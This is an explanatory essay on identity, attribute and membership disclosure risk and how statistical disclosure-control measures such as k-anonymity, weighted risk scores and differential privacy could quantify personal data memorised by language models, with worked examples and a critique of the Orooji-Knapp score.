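# Identity and attribute disclosure risk as a measure of personal data memorised by language models

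## What disclosure and memorisation mean

Statistical disclosure control is the practice of publishing data about people without revealing facts about any one of them. It began in national statistical offices. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, find no founding paper or theorem behind it. Practitioners developed it gradually as problems came up, and it became an academic field when computers let researchers process detailed files about individuals and many more organisations began to hold data that could help an attacker. There is always a trade-off between disclosure risk and usefulness, so an office looks for a release that keeps the risk below some ceiling and still leaves the data worth analysing.

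Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also disclose personal data. Developers train them on enormous collections of text containing names, addresses and illnesses, and users can later extract some of these details. Researchers who study this mostly ask whether they can extract a given piece of training text, or whether they can tell that a text was in the training set. Statisticians would ask whether someone can identify a person, and whether someone can learn a sensitive fact about that person. It would be convenient to measure both of these risks for a language model with one number, but much of the difficulty in doing so is apparent from the definitions.

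### Three kinds of disclosure

Suppose a clinic deletes the names from its files and publishes this table of seven (invented) patients.

| Record | Decade of birth | Sex | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950s | F | North | Diabetes |
| 2 | 1950s | F | North | Diabetes |
| 3 | 1950s | F | North | Diabetes |
| 4 | 1980s | M | South | Asthma |
| 5 | 1980s | M | South | Migraine |
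| 6 | 1980s | M | South | Fracture |
| 7 | 1930s | M | East | Influenza |

The deleted names were direct identifiers, which point to one person on their own, as passport numbers do. Decade of birth, sex and district are quasi-identifiers. None of them identifies anybody alone, but a combination may, if an attacker knows it about the target and nobody else shares it. Diagnosis is the sensitive attribute, the fact whose disclosure could harm the patient. These labels depend partly on the attacker's knowledge, which is whatever someone knows about the target before opening the table. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, count a fact as a quasi-identifier only if an adversary could plausibly have it. By that test, a home district is a quasi-identifier, but last Tuesday's cholesterol reading usually is not.

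*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure, or re-identification, happens when an attacker correctly links released information to a particular person. Attribute disclosure happens when the attacker learns a sensitive fact about a person, exactly or approximately, such as their salary to within a few hundred euros. Membership disclosure happens when the attacker learns that a person's data was in the dataset.

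Identity disclosure and attribute disclosure often occur together, but either can occur alone. Otto was born in 1934 and lives in East. His daughter can identify record 7 as his, but she sat through his consultation at the clinic and learns nothing new from it, so this is identity disclosure without attribute disclosure. Ruth was born in 1952 and lives in North. Her neighbour knows that she is a patient but can't tell which of three matching records is hers. All three patients have diabetes, so the neighbour still learns Ruth's diagnosis, which is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) notes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that a re-identified record may hold nothing confidential, and that indistinguishable records may share the same confidential value.

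Ruth's neighbour needed to know beforehand that she was in the table. For someone who did not know, finding out would be membership disclosure, and how much it matters depends on the dataset. Domingo-Ferrer notes that if everyone in the dataset has the same disease, membership reveals a person's diagnosis even if the data has no column for disease. In a full national census, membership reveals nothing, since everyone is included.

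People disagree about which kind of disclosure deserves the most concern. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez regard attribute disclosure as the most serious and the other two as harmful only when they lead to it. European regulators tend to treat identification as a concern in itself. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, treat a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without learning a fact such as a diagnosis.

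### The governor's hospital record

The standard example of quasi-identifiers comes from Massachusetts. In the 1990s the state's Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for public employees, gave researchers a copy of its patient data and sold another to industry. The data covered about 135,000 employees and family members. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes how she identified one of the patients, William Weld, the state's governor, who lived in Cambridge. She bought the city's voter registration list for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex, and the medical data also included the last three. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only he lived in his five-digit postcode. His postcode, birth date and sex were therefore enough to link his name to his diagnoses and medications.

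Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) were probably, like him, unique on birth date, sex and postcode. In Cambridge, two sexes, five postcodes and 365 birthdays in each of a hundred years make 365,000 possible combinations. The voter list held only 54,805 people, so a great many of them were bound to have a combination to themselves.

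Sweeney's exact figure of 87% is doubtful. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, and could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. Golle's figures are safer to use because he published his procedure, though the 87% is still cited. He also found that only 0.2% of people are unique if the attacker has the year of birth instead of the full date, which is a good reason to coarsen dates before publishing data.

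The Weld story also needs correcting, because the voter list alone could not prove that the medical record was his. According to *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012), the list covered only about 55% of the city's population, so an unlisted man in the same postcode might have shared the governor's birthday. Barth-Jones uses a census count of 174 men aged 50 in that postcode to estimate a 62% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. The match was secure because Weld had collapsed in public in May 1996, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had read the coverage could have confirmed the record from those details, without the voter list.

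### k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A table has this property if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. An attacker who knows only the quasi-identifiers then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right record. The data holder can make a table k-anonymous by coarsening values, such as replacing a birth date with a decade, or by deleting records that don't meet the condition. The clinic's table becomes 3-anonymous once the clinic removes Otto's record. The method assumes, as Sweeney states, that the holder can tell which attributes also appear in outside sources. If the holder misjudges this, the published table is less anonymous than intended.

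k-anonymity does nothing for Ruth. Her group of three satisfies it and still gives her diabetes away, a weakness that Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call the homogeneity attack. They also estimate how often it would arise by pure chance. Take 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses that have nothing to do with age or address. The probability that all five members of a group agree is 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81, which leaves about 148 groups and 740 people exposed. In the small table with which Sweeney illustrates k-anonymity, two of the five groups have this defect.

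The l-diversity criterion requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. On the simplest reading, that means l different values. Records 1 to 3 all have the same value, so they fail for any l above 1, while records 4 to 6 have three different values and pass for l up to 3.

Counting values is a crude test. In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) give the example of a table in which 1% of people test positive for a virus. A group with half positives and half negatives is as diverse as a two-valued attribute allows, yet an attacker who knows that someone is in the group can raise their estimate of that person's chance of infection from 1% to 50%. Different values can also reveal the same information. If the only diagnoses in a group are gastritis, gastric ulcer and stomach cancer, the attacker still learns that the target has a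 stomach complaint.

t-closeness requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute within each group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. In the clinic's six remaining records, half the patients have diabetes, and asthma, migraine and fracture account for a sixth each. If the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, it is 0.5 for both Ruth's group and the varied group from South. The South group's distance is this large because membership rules out diabetes, which half the patients have. Li and colleagues prefer a measure that also reflects how far apart two values are, so that a shift between neighbouring salaries counts for less than a shift from the bottom of the scale to the top.

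### Success and baseline

t-closeness is based on a thought experiment in which an observer's initial opinion about a person's diagnosis changes twice. It changes first when the observer learns how common each diagnosis is in the whole table, and again when the observer sees the full release and finds the person's group. Li and colleagues limit only the second change, because the first comes from knowledge about the population, which the table is published to provide.

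An attack's gain is its success rate minus the baseline, which is the attacker's chance of success without access to the person's data or to anything learned from it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people over 75 have high blood pressure. Someone who knows only that Ivan is 80 can guess that he has it, and such guesses will be right 70% of the time, so the baseline is 70%. An attack on a published table that is right 72% of the time gains two percentage points. Now suppose that 1% of people have some other condition, and that half of the people an attack names as having it do have it. The attack's success rate is lower, at 50%, but its gain is 49 points. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) distinguishes absolute disclosure risk, the attacker's chance of reaching the truth, from relative disclosure risk, which compares what the attacker believes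 after the release with some earlier or counterfactual belief.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give an example in which the gain is zero. If 98% of construction workers are men, an attack can predict their sex with 98% accuracy by always answering "male". To compute a baseline, they remove the target from the original data and let the best available method predict the target's attribute from the rest. They don't assume that any real attacker has all that data. The baseline measures how accurate a guess can be without reducing the target's privacy.

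A poor baseline can greatly exaggerate disclosure risk. Francis and Wagner revisit a 2014 experiment by Fredrikson and colleagues on a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack appeared to gain 22% over a baseline that used only how common each value was, but it gained 3% over its own results on people outside the training data. Similarly, the EDPB guidelines count an inference against a dataset only if it relies on that data and could not have come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

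### What it means for a model to memorise a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the training text more probable.

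Suppose a ten-digit telephone number follows a woman's name in one training document, and treat each digit as a token. A model that has learned only what telephone numbers look like gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the complete number has a chance of about one in ten billion. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole number after her name about 35% of the time. General knowledge of telephone numbers cannot explain such a high probability. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorisation as unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. Memorisation in this sense is a property of the model, whether or not anyone ever prompts it to produce the text.

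"Unusually high" implies a comparison, so the baseline is needed here too. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes it in the definition of memorisation. Under that definition, memorisation of a string begins when the model predicts the string better than the same kind of model could ever have done by learning the language from the other training texts.

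*FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a sequence of training tokens exactly, from factual memorisation, in which it gives the content in different words. Models very often learn facts without memorising verbatim any document that contains them. This matters for personal data because a paraphrase discloses a person's diagnosis as much as the original wording does.

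Researchers test for memorised text in two main ways. An extraction test checks whether a model outputs a particular piece of training data, or gives it high probability. A membership test, or membership inference attack, uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in the training set.

Neither result corresponds directly to the statisticians' terms. An extracted telephone number is not yet an identity disclosure, because somebody still has to link it correctly to its owner. A membership test estimates whether a text was in the training data, and that text may concern one person, several or nobody. Anyone can read a published table, but with a released model, as Domingo-Ferrer points out, an attacker has to mount an attack before learning anything about the training data, and what they learn depends on the attack. Inspecting the parameters is little help, because researchers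 usually cannot tell where in a model a given piece of information is stored.

The older measures all begin by counting records in a table. The clinic can count the records that share a decade, a sex and a district, and the diagnoses among them. A language model has no group of k rows in which Ruth might be hidden, and no "diagnosis" column. Even the training text seldom has one record per person. Ruth might appear in forty documents, or in half a sentence of somebody else's document. A combined score for a language model therefore has to be based on counting something else.

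## The case for one score weighted by what an attacker may know

A combined score already exists for microdata, which are tables with one record per person. Orooji and Knapp (2019) describe it in *A Novel Microdata Privacy Disclosure Risk Measure*. The publisher of a table estimates how likely an attacker is to know each column, and the score covers every combination of columns that an attacker might know, so it needs no fixed list of quasi-identifiers.

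A weighted score can account for some attackers being much more common than others. A table that exposes Ruth to any neighbour is worse than one that exposes her only to someone who knows her admission dates. The dissertation *Optimizing the Privacy Risk - Utility Framework in Data Publication* points out that a possible disclosure is not necessarily likely. A publisher who ignores this difference may distort the data for no benefit, or protect it too little.

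### Two complaints about older measures

Orooji and Knapp first object that older measures treat identity disclosure and attribute disclosure separately. For identity disclosure, statisticians estimate whether a rare combination of values in the table is also rare in the population, or count how many records an attacker could match against an outside file. For attribute disclosure, Orooji and Knapp found mainly conditions such as l-diversity and t-closeness, which a table either meets or fails. This is slightly unfair, since the smallest t that a table satisfies is also a number, but it describes only the worst group in the table. A publisher who wants to know which people are most exposed needs a figure for each record.

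The second complaint is that older methods fix in advance which columns are quasi-identifiers and which are sensitive. Attackers differ in what they know, and one column can be both. A person's occupation may help a stranger find their record, and it may also be what the stranger wants to learn.

An existing way to avoid guessing what an attacker knows is to assume that they know everything. *Disclosure risk assessment via record linkage by a maximum-knowledge attacker* (Domingo-Ferrer, Ricci and Soria-Comas, 2015) uses such an attacker to test anonymised tables. Orooji and Knapp describe this attacker as someone who knows every quasi-identifier value in the table, but the definition in *New Directions in Anonymization* (Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar, 2015) goes further, giving the attacker the entire original and anonymised tables and withholding only the links between their records.

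Such an attacker can undo much of the protection. Suppose a statistical office adds random noise to salaries, and one released salary is the fourteenth lowest in the new table. The attacker replaces it with the fourteenth lowest salary in the original. Doing this in every column removes the noise, so the attacker only has to work out how the office shuffled the values. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar try this on twenty records with three columns of numbers, matching each original record to the released record with the closest ranks. The attacker links five records correctly, gets several candidates for four, and misidentifies eleven, but can't be certain which five are right.

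This is a severe test, and *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) points out that no deterministic method of anonymisation can pass it, because the attacker can apply the same method to the original table and see where each record goes. *On some consequences of the permutation paradigm for data anonymization* (2017) gives the usual objection that someone who already holds the original data has nothing to gain except knowledge of how the office protected it. The maximum-knowledge attacker is therefore a reasonable worst case for identity disclosure but a poor one for attribute disclosure, since an attacker who already knows every diagnosis cannot learn one. Orooji and Knapp deal with this by assuming that the attacker may know any part of a record and asking what the attacker could still learn.

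### How the score works

The score follows the usual formula in risk assessment, likelihood times consequence. Orooji and Knapp divide the columns of the table into a known set K, which the attacker knows about the target, and an unknown set U, which contains all the others. They calculate a likelihood from K and a consequence from U. They then repeat this for every possible division and add up the results:

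D(r) = sum over all K of L(K) × α × C(U)

D(r) is the score of record r, and α is a constant larger than 1. An attacker may or may not know each column, so a table with m columns has 2^m divisions into known columns (K) and unknown columns (U). A column such as occupation is in K for half of these divisions and in U for the other half, so it can serve as both a quasi-identifier and a sensitive attribute.

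The likelihood L(K) is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that the facts in K are publicly known, which Orooji and Knapp calculate by multiplying the probabilities for each column. The second is 1/count, where count is the number of records in the table that match r on every column in K. If four records match, the attacker has a one in four chance of picking the right one.

The consequence C(U) is a sum over the unknown columns. The publisher gives each column, and each value in it, a sensitivity weight between 0 and 1, then multiplies the two weights. A diagnosis of cancer can therefore count as more sensitive than a diagnosis of flu.

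Orooji and Knapp illustrate the score with five invented records.

| Record | Age | Gender | Race | Income | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 34 | Male | Black | 60K | Flu |
| r2 | 19 | Female | White | 36K | Flu |
| r3 | 40 | Male | Asian-Pacific Islander | 45K | Flu |
| r4 | 34 | Male | Black | 50K | Cancer |
| r5 | 51 | Female | Black | 65K | Flu |

The assumed probability of being publicly known is 0.3 for age, 0.8 for gender, 0.7 for race, 0.005 for income and 0.001 for disease. Only income and disease are treated as sensitive, with column weights of 0.9 and 1. The value weights are 0.7 for an income between 40K and 70K, 1 for cancer and 0.2 for flu.

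An attacker might know the age, gender and race of r4, the man with cancer. The probability that the attacker knows these three facts is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168. Two records, r1 and r4, match them, so the likelihood is 0.168 × 1/2 = 0.084. The attacker could still learn his income and his disease, so the consequence is 0.9 × 0.7 + 1 × 1 = 1.63. This division adds 0.084 × 1.63, or about 0.137, to r4's score before multiplication by α. The table has five columns, so there are 31 other divisions.

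Orooji and Knapp include α to magnify the effect of the consequence. But α multiplies every term equally, so raising it from 1 to 100 multiplies the whole score by 100 without making consequence matter more relative to likelihood.

### The test on school records

For their main test, Orooji and Knapp used a confidential file on 1,009,993 students who attended public schools in Louisiana between 1999 and 2011. Its 27 columns included age, gender, ethnicity, homelessness, and whether the student had dropped out or had contact with the juvenile justice or prison systems. Twenty-seven columns give 2^27, or 134,217,728, divisions for each student.

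They reduced this number with a pruning algorithm. It arranges the known sets as a tree that starts from the empty set and adds one column at each level. Adding a column multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability never rises further down a branch. Once it drops below a chosen threshold, the algorithm can discard the whole branch without calculating the rest. In the five-record example, a threshold of 0.01 removes every set that contains income or disease and leaves 8 of the 32 sets. Those 8 account for about 99% of r4's score. In the school file, the same threshold left 111 sets.

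Orooji and Knapp set α to 100 and gave gender a probability of 0.8, age 0.05, dropping out 0.005 and contact with the prison system 0.001. Of the million students, 15,651 (1.55%) scored above 0.01, which they treated as high risk.

With a score for each record, a publisher can alter only the records that need it. Orooji and Knapp (2019), in *Improving Suppression to Reduce Disclosure Risk and Enhance Data Utility*, tried this on the same file. For each high-risk student, they found the known set that contributed most to the score and deleted the student's values in those columns. The number of high-risk records fell by 45%, to 8,597, and by their measure the file lost only 0.39% of its information. It lost more when they enforced k-anonymity, l-diversity or t-closeness, but the comparison favours their method, which left thousands of records above its own threshold. Some students' scores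 rose, because deleting a value makes it rarer in the table and the people who still have it easier to pick out.

Orooji developed the score further in her doctoral dissertation, *A Novel Privacy Disclosure Risk Measure and Optimizing Privacy Preserving Data Publishing Techniques* (2019), and named it the Flexible Adversary Disclosure Risk measure. The journal version is Orooji, Rabbanian and Knapp (2023), *Flexible adversary disclosure risk measure for identity and attribute disclosure attacks*. The 2018 formula varies what the attacker knows and treats everything else as the target. The newer measure also covers all the facts the attacker might be after, and a publisher can set it to reflect a preference for particular ones. The dissertation combines the measure with an algorithm that coarsens a table step by step and is meant to keep both the risk and the loss of information low. Both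 works use a public extract from the 1994 US census, so other researchers can repeat their tests, unlike those on the school file.

### Adding up the sample table

Orooji and Knapp did not raise most of the following objections to the 2018 formula. Those objections come from redoing their sum by hand, which takes a few minutes for r4. The table below shows the eight divisions in which income and disease are both unknown.

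| Facts known about r4 | Probability in the formula | Matching records | Likelihood | Chance that exactly these are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.042 |
| Age | 0.3 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 3 | 0.267 | 0.168 |
| Race | 0.7 | 3 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| Age, gender | 0.24 | 2 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Age, race | 0.21 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Gender, race | 0.56 | 2 | 0.280 | 0.392 |
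| Age, gender, race | 0.168 | 2 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| Total | 3.978 | | 1.439 | 1.000 |

It is hard to read the score as an average over possible attackers, because the weights in an average have to add up to 1 and the entries in the second column add up to nearly 4. With the other 24 divisions included, the total is 1.3 × 1.8 × 1.7 × 1.005 × 1.001, or about 4.002.

This happens because 0.3 × 0.8 is the chance that an attacker knows *at least* the age and gender. The formula therefore counts an attacker who knows age, gender and race eight times, once for each subset of those facts, including the empty one. It also gives the most weight to the attacker who knows nothing, although only about 4% of attackers would know none of the facts if these probabilities were right.

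As a result, r4's score before multiplication by α is 2.37. The worst outcome for him, somebody learning both his income and his disease, has a consequence of 1.63. An expected harm can't be greater than the greatest possible harm, so the score is not an expected harm, and it is hard to say what else it might be.

The inflation also depends on how many columns the table has. Suppose the publisher adds a column for country of residence, with the same value for all five people, a sensitivity of zero and a 0.9 probability that an attacker knows it. Nobody can learn anything new from this column, but every known set now appears twice, once without the country and once with it, so everybody's score is multiplied by 1.9. A fixed threshold such as 0.01 therefore means something different in each table.

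The publisher can easily fix this by weighting each set by the chance that the attacker knows exactly those facts and no others. This means also multiplying by (1 − p) for each unknown column, where p is the probability that the attacker knows that column. The weights then add up to 1, and r4's score becomes 0.72. This is the average consequence for r4 if an attacker with randomly drawn knowledge picks at random among the matching records. The useless country column no longer affects the score.

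The two versions differ even more when a sensitive fact becomes public. Suppose everyone knows r4's income, so the probability that an attacker knows it is 1. The original formula raises his score from 2.37 to 6.33, and part of that still comes from the harm of revealing his income. With the corrected weights the score is 1.00, because any attacker can find his record by his income and will almost always learn one new fact, his cancer.

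### What pruning leaves out

Pruning removes very little from a table of five people but may remove a great deal from a table of a million. The algorithm discards any set of facts that an attacker is unlikely to know, without checking how many records match. For example, it discards a set with a probability of 0.009, which is below the cutoff of 0.01, even if that set singles out one student and leaves one fully sensitive fact to discover. With α at 100, this set alone would have added 0.9 to the student's score, ninety times the threshold for high risk. Yet the algorithm keeps the set that contains only gender, which matches around half a million students and adds about 0.00016 for the same fact.

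Pruning can only lower a score, so the 1.55% of students whom Orooji and Knapp count as high risk is a minimum under their formula, and the real share could be much larger.

It also partly undoes their answer to the second complaint. In the companion paper, only 10 of the 27 columns have a probability above 0.01. After pruning, the attacker can never know the other 17, so the score still has a fixed list of 10 possible quasi-identifiers. Dropping out of school is one of the excluded facts, though any former classmate might know it.

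With the corrected weights, a publisher would not need to prune. They could draw known sets at random according to their probabilities, calculate the likelihood and consequence for each, and take the average. A set with a probability of 0.009 would turn up about 90 times in 10,000 draws, so it would affect the result in proportion to its probability.

### Matching records and what they reveal

The factor 1/count has the same weakness as k-anonymity, which did not keep Ruth's diagnosis from her neighbour. Both women in the sample table have flu, so an attacker who knows only that the target is female can be sure she has flu, but the formula halves the consequence because two records match.

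Larger groups can make the error worse. *Information theoretic-based privacy risk evaluation for data anonymization* (2021) compares two anonymised tables. In the first, each group has three patients with three different diseases, so an attacker who knows a patient's group has a 33% chance of guessing the patient's disease. In the second, each group has five patients, three of them with diabetes, so an attacker who guesses diabetes has a 60% chance of being right. But 1/count falls from 1/3 to 1/5, which lowers the score of a patient with diabetes.

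Replacing 1/count with the share of matching records that have the target's sensitive value fixes this. The share is 1 for the two women, since both have flu. Folz, Vidanalage and colleagues (2025) already calculate this share for each record in *Scoring System for Quantifying the Privacy in Re-Identification of Tabular Datasets*, but they fix one set of quasi-identifiers and one sensitive attribute beforehand. A publisher could calculate it for every set of known columns and every unknown column. The result for r4 stays at 0.72 because nobody else in the table has cancer or earns exactly 50K.

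However, the share needs a baseline. In the table with groups of five, 60% of patients have diabetes, so knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't improve the guess. A publisher who used the share alone would give high scores to everyone with a common disease. Subtracting the share in the whole table is a rough correction, and a better one would also leave out the target's own record.

A score repaired in this way measures attribute disclosure, and identification counts only as a means to it. This was largely true of the original score too. If all of a student's sensitive values have a weight of 0, the consequence is 0 and so is the score, however easily an attacker can identify the student. This suits those who, like Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, consider attribute disclosure the most serious kind, but not the European regulators, who worry about identification in itself. A publisher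 who agrees with the regulators could add a separate term for identification, with 1/count as its likelihood and its own sensitivity weight. The score would then measure both kinds of disclosure, but someone would have to decide how bad it is to be identified compared with having one's cancer revealed.

### Counting in the table or in the population

Orooji and Knapp count matching records in the table. This is correct if the attacker knows that the target is in the table. Privacy specialists call this case prosecutor risk (Sondeck and Laurent, 2025, *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets*). If the attacker doesn't know this, the target may be one of many people outside the table who have the same values, and 1/count exaggerates the chance of a correct match.

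Survey statisticians solved this problem long ago, and the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) gives a standard formula for a record that is unique in a sample. Let λ be the expected number of people in the population with the record's combination of values, and π the fraction of the population in the sample. The expected value of 1 over the population count is then (1 − e^(−λ(1−π))) / (λ(1−π)). If λ is 5 and the sample includes a fifth of the population, this is about 0.25, whereas 1 over the sample count is 1. *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata* interprets this kind of figure as the probability that an observed match between a record and a person is correct.

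So the publisher can repair this fault if it can estimate λ for each combination of values. The estimates come from a statistical model and will be less reliable for rare combinations of many columns, which matter most here. The fault is probably minor for the Louisiana file, because an attacker who knows that someone attended a public school there in those years can usually assume that the student is in the file.

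### Where the probabilities come from

The remaining faults concern the probabilities that facts are publicly known. Orooji and Knapp multiply these probabilities, which they say keeps the calculation manageable. This assumes that knowing one fact is independent of knowing another, but an attacker who knows one fact about a person tends to know others. Suppose half of all potential attackers are acquaintances who know a man's age, ethnicity and school, and the other half are strangers who know none of these. Each fact has a probability of 0.5, so multiplication gives a 0.125 chance that an attacker knows all three, when the real chance is 0.5. The formula therefore gives too little weight to the well-informed attackers who are most likely to find the right record.

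A publisher could instead describe a few kinds of attacker, such as a classmate, an employer and a stranger with a search engine, and estimate how common each is. In *How Attacker Knowledge Affects Privacy Risks*, Halvorsen, Steffensen and colleagues (2022) go further and represent an attacker's beliefs as a probability distribution over the data. They compare two attackers who see anonymised Danish records of COVID-19 infections. One doesn't know how common infection is in each age group, and the other has read the public statistics. A publisher who planned only for the first attacker would overestimate the risks of identity and attribute disclosure for people under 80, and underestimate both for people aged 80 and over. Halvorsen and colleagues report the two risks separately, but their way of describing attackers would work equally well in a combined score.

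This improves the form of the probabilities but doesn't supply their values. Orooji and Knapp write that publishers assign them "intuitively", and even their own values for age differ, from 0.3 in the sample table to 0.05 in the school file. They may have had a reason for the difference, but they don't give one, and anybody who knows a student personally will know roughly how old they are. They acknowledge in the companion paper that the effect of these settings on the score still needs study.

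Sondeck and Laurent offer publishers a little more guidance. They grade each column on a four-level scale of exposure, from facts that stay within one specialised operation, such as some medical test results, to facts that anyone can find through a search engine or a social network. For sensitivity, they use the French data protection authority's scale of bodily, material and moral harm. Two publishers would be more likely to agree on these grades than on whether a probability should be 0.005 or 0.05. But the grades are judgements, and they don't measure how many attackers know a given fact.

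Specialists in synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) have kept the older approach for now. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of thirteen experts agreed that measures of disclosure should use quasi-identifiers chosen by whoever controls the data, which may include every column. The paper also separates vulnerability, which is a property of the data, from risk, which includes circumstances such as the likelihood of an attack. Orooji and Knapp's score multiplies one by the other. Anyone who holds the table can check the number of matching records, but the probability of being publicly known is an opinion about the outside world.

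Until someone measures what attackers know, a publisher can calculate the corrected score several times with different plausible probabilities. Records that rank near the top every time need protection whichever set of probabilities is right. If a record's rank depends on whether the probability that an attacker knows the person's age is set to 0.05 or 0.3, the score gives little reason to treat the record as either safe or dangerous.

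## The case for one worst-case bound

A publisher who can't estimate what attackers know can instead limit what any attacker could gain. The maximum-knowledge attacker already knows every diagnosis, so has nothing to gain. A more useful worst case is an attacker who holds every record except the target's and may already have a good idea of what the missing one contains. Differential privacy limits how much this attacker can learn. A 2025 theorem converts that limit into a single number that covers re-identification, attribute inference (guessing a sensitive fact) and reconstruction of whole records.

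### Differential privacy

Suppose the clinic publishes only the number of its patients with diabetes, which is 3. Ruth's neighbour knows every other patient's diagnosis. Two of them have diabetes, so Ruth must be the third. The clinic can prevent this inference by adding random noise to the number. It might then publish 2.4 or 3.7 whether or not Ruth has diabetes, so the neighbour can't be sure whether she does.

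Differential privacy specifies how similar the two cases have to be. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a noisy count or a trained model. Two datasets S and S′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in E] + δ

If ε and δ are both 0, the output has the same distribution with or without Ruth's record, so it reveals nothing about her. As Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out, the output is then also unrelated to everyone else's records, which makes it useless for analysis. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including or removing her record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e (about 2.72). A positive δ allows rare outputs to exceed this limit, and the guarantee is called "pure" when δ is 0. For a count,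 the clinic can achieve a pure guarantee by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε.

Two properties make differential privacy suitable for worst-case reasoning. An attacker can't weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on the output, whatever else they know. The privacy losses from several releases also add up, so two releases with an ε of 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. k-anonymity has no such rule, and two overlapping 3-anonymous tables may together leave a patient with no protection.

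Developers can train a language model with differential privacy using DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would make the example more probable. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, averages the gradients of many examples and adds random noise. The size limit restricts how much one example can change the model, and the noise hides much of that change.

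### The trade-off curve

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use an equivalent description, based on an attacker who tries to tell whether a given record was in the dataset. A false positive is a "yes" for a record that wasn't there, and a false negative is a "no" for a record that was. The trade-off curve f gives, for each false positive rate α, the lowest false negative rate that any test could achieve. If the output reveals nothing, nobody can do better than answering "yes" at random, and f(α) = 1 − α. For pure differential privacy,

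f(α) = the larger of 1 − e^ε × α and e^(−ε) × (1 − α)

With an ε of 1, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% must miss at least 97.3% of the records that were in the data.

The curve contains more information than ε and δ. Two procedures can have the same ε and δ but different curves, so anyone who calculates a risk from ε and δ alone has to assume the worst curve that fits them.

### Singling out without quasi-identifiers

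To cover re-identification, Kulynych and colleagues needed a definition that doesn't depend on quasi-identifiers. They adapted one from Cohen and Nissim's *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019). The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, mentions singling out as a way to identify a person. Cohen and Nissim represent it with a predicate, a yes-or-no condition on a record. A predicate isolates someone if exactly one record in the original dataset meets it. The condition can use any combination of facts, so nobody has to decide beforehand which facts are identifying.

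Isolating someone proves little on its own, because an attacker can do it by luck. In a group of 365 random Americans, the condition (or predicate) "born on 15 March" matches exactly one person with a probability of 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or about 37%, and an attacker can think of it without seeing any data. But "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist" would almost never match anyone in the group by luck. If an attacker who has seen a release isolates someone 10% of the time with conditions like this, the release must have helped. The baseline therefore depends on the predicate's weight w, the chance that it matches a random person, and for n records it is n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). Predicate singling out means isolating a record much more often than this baseline.

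k-anonymity doesn't prevent it. A k-anonymous table with many columns gives a detailed description of each group of k people. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that about one person in k meets, such as a range of birthdays, and isolates someone about 37% of the time. The combined predicate is so specific that its baseline is close to zero. Differential privacy does prevent predicate singling out, because a very specific predicate that reliably matches someone in the dataset must depend heavily on that person's record. An advisory body of European data protection authorities had concluded the reverse, that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and differential privacy may not.

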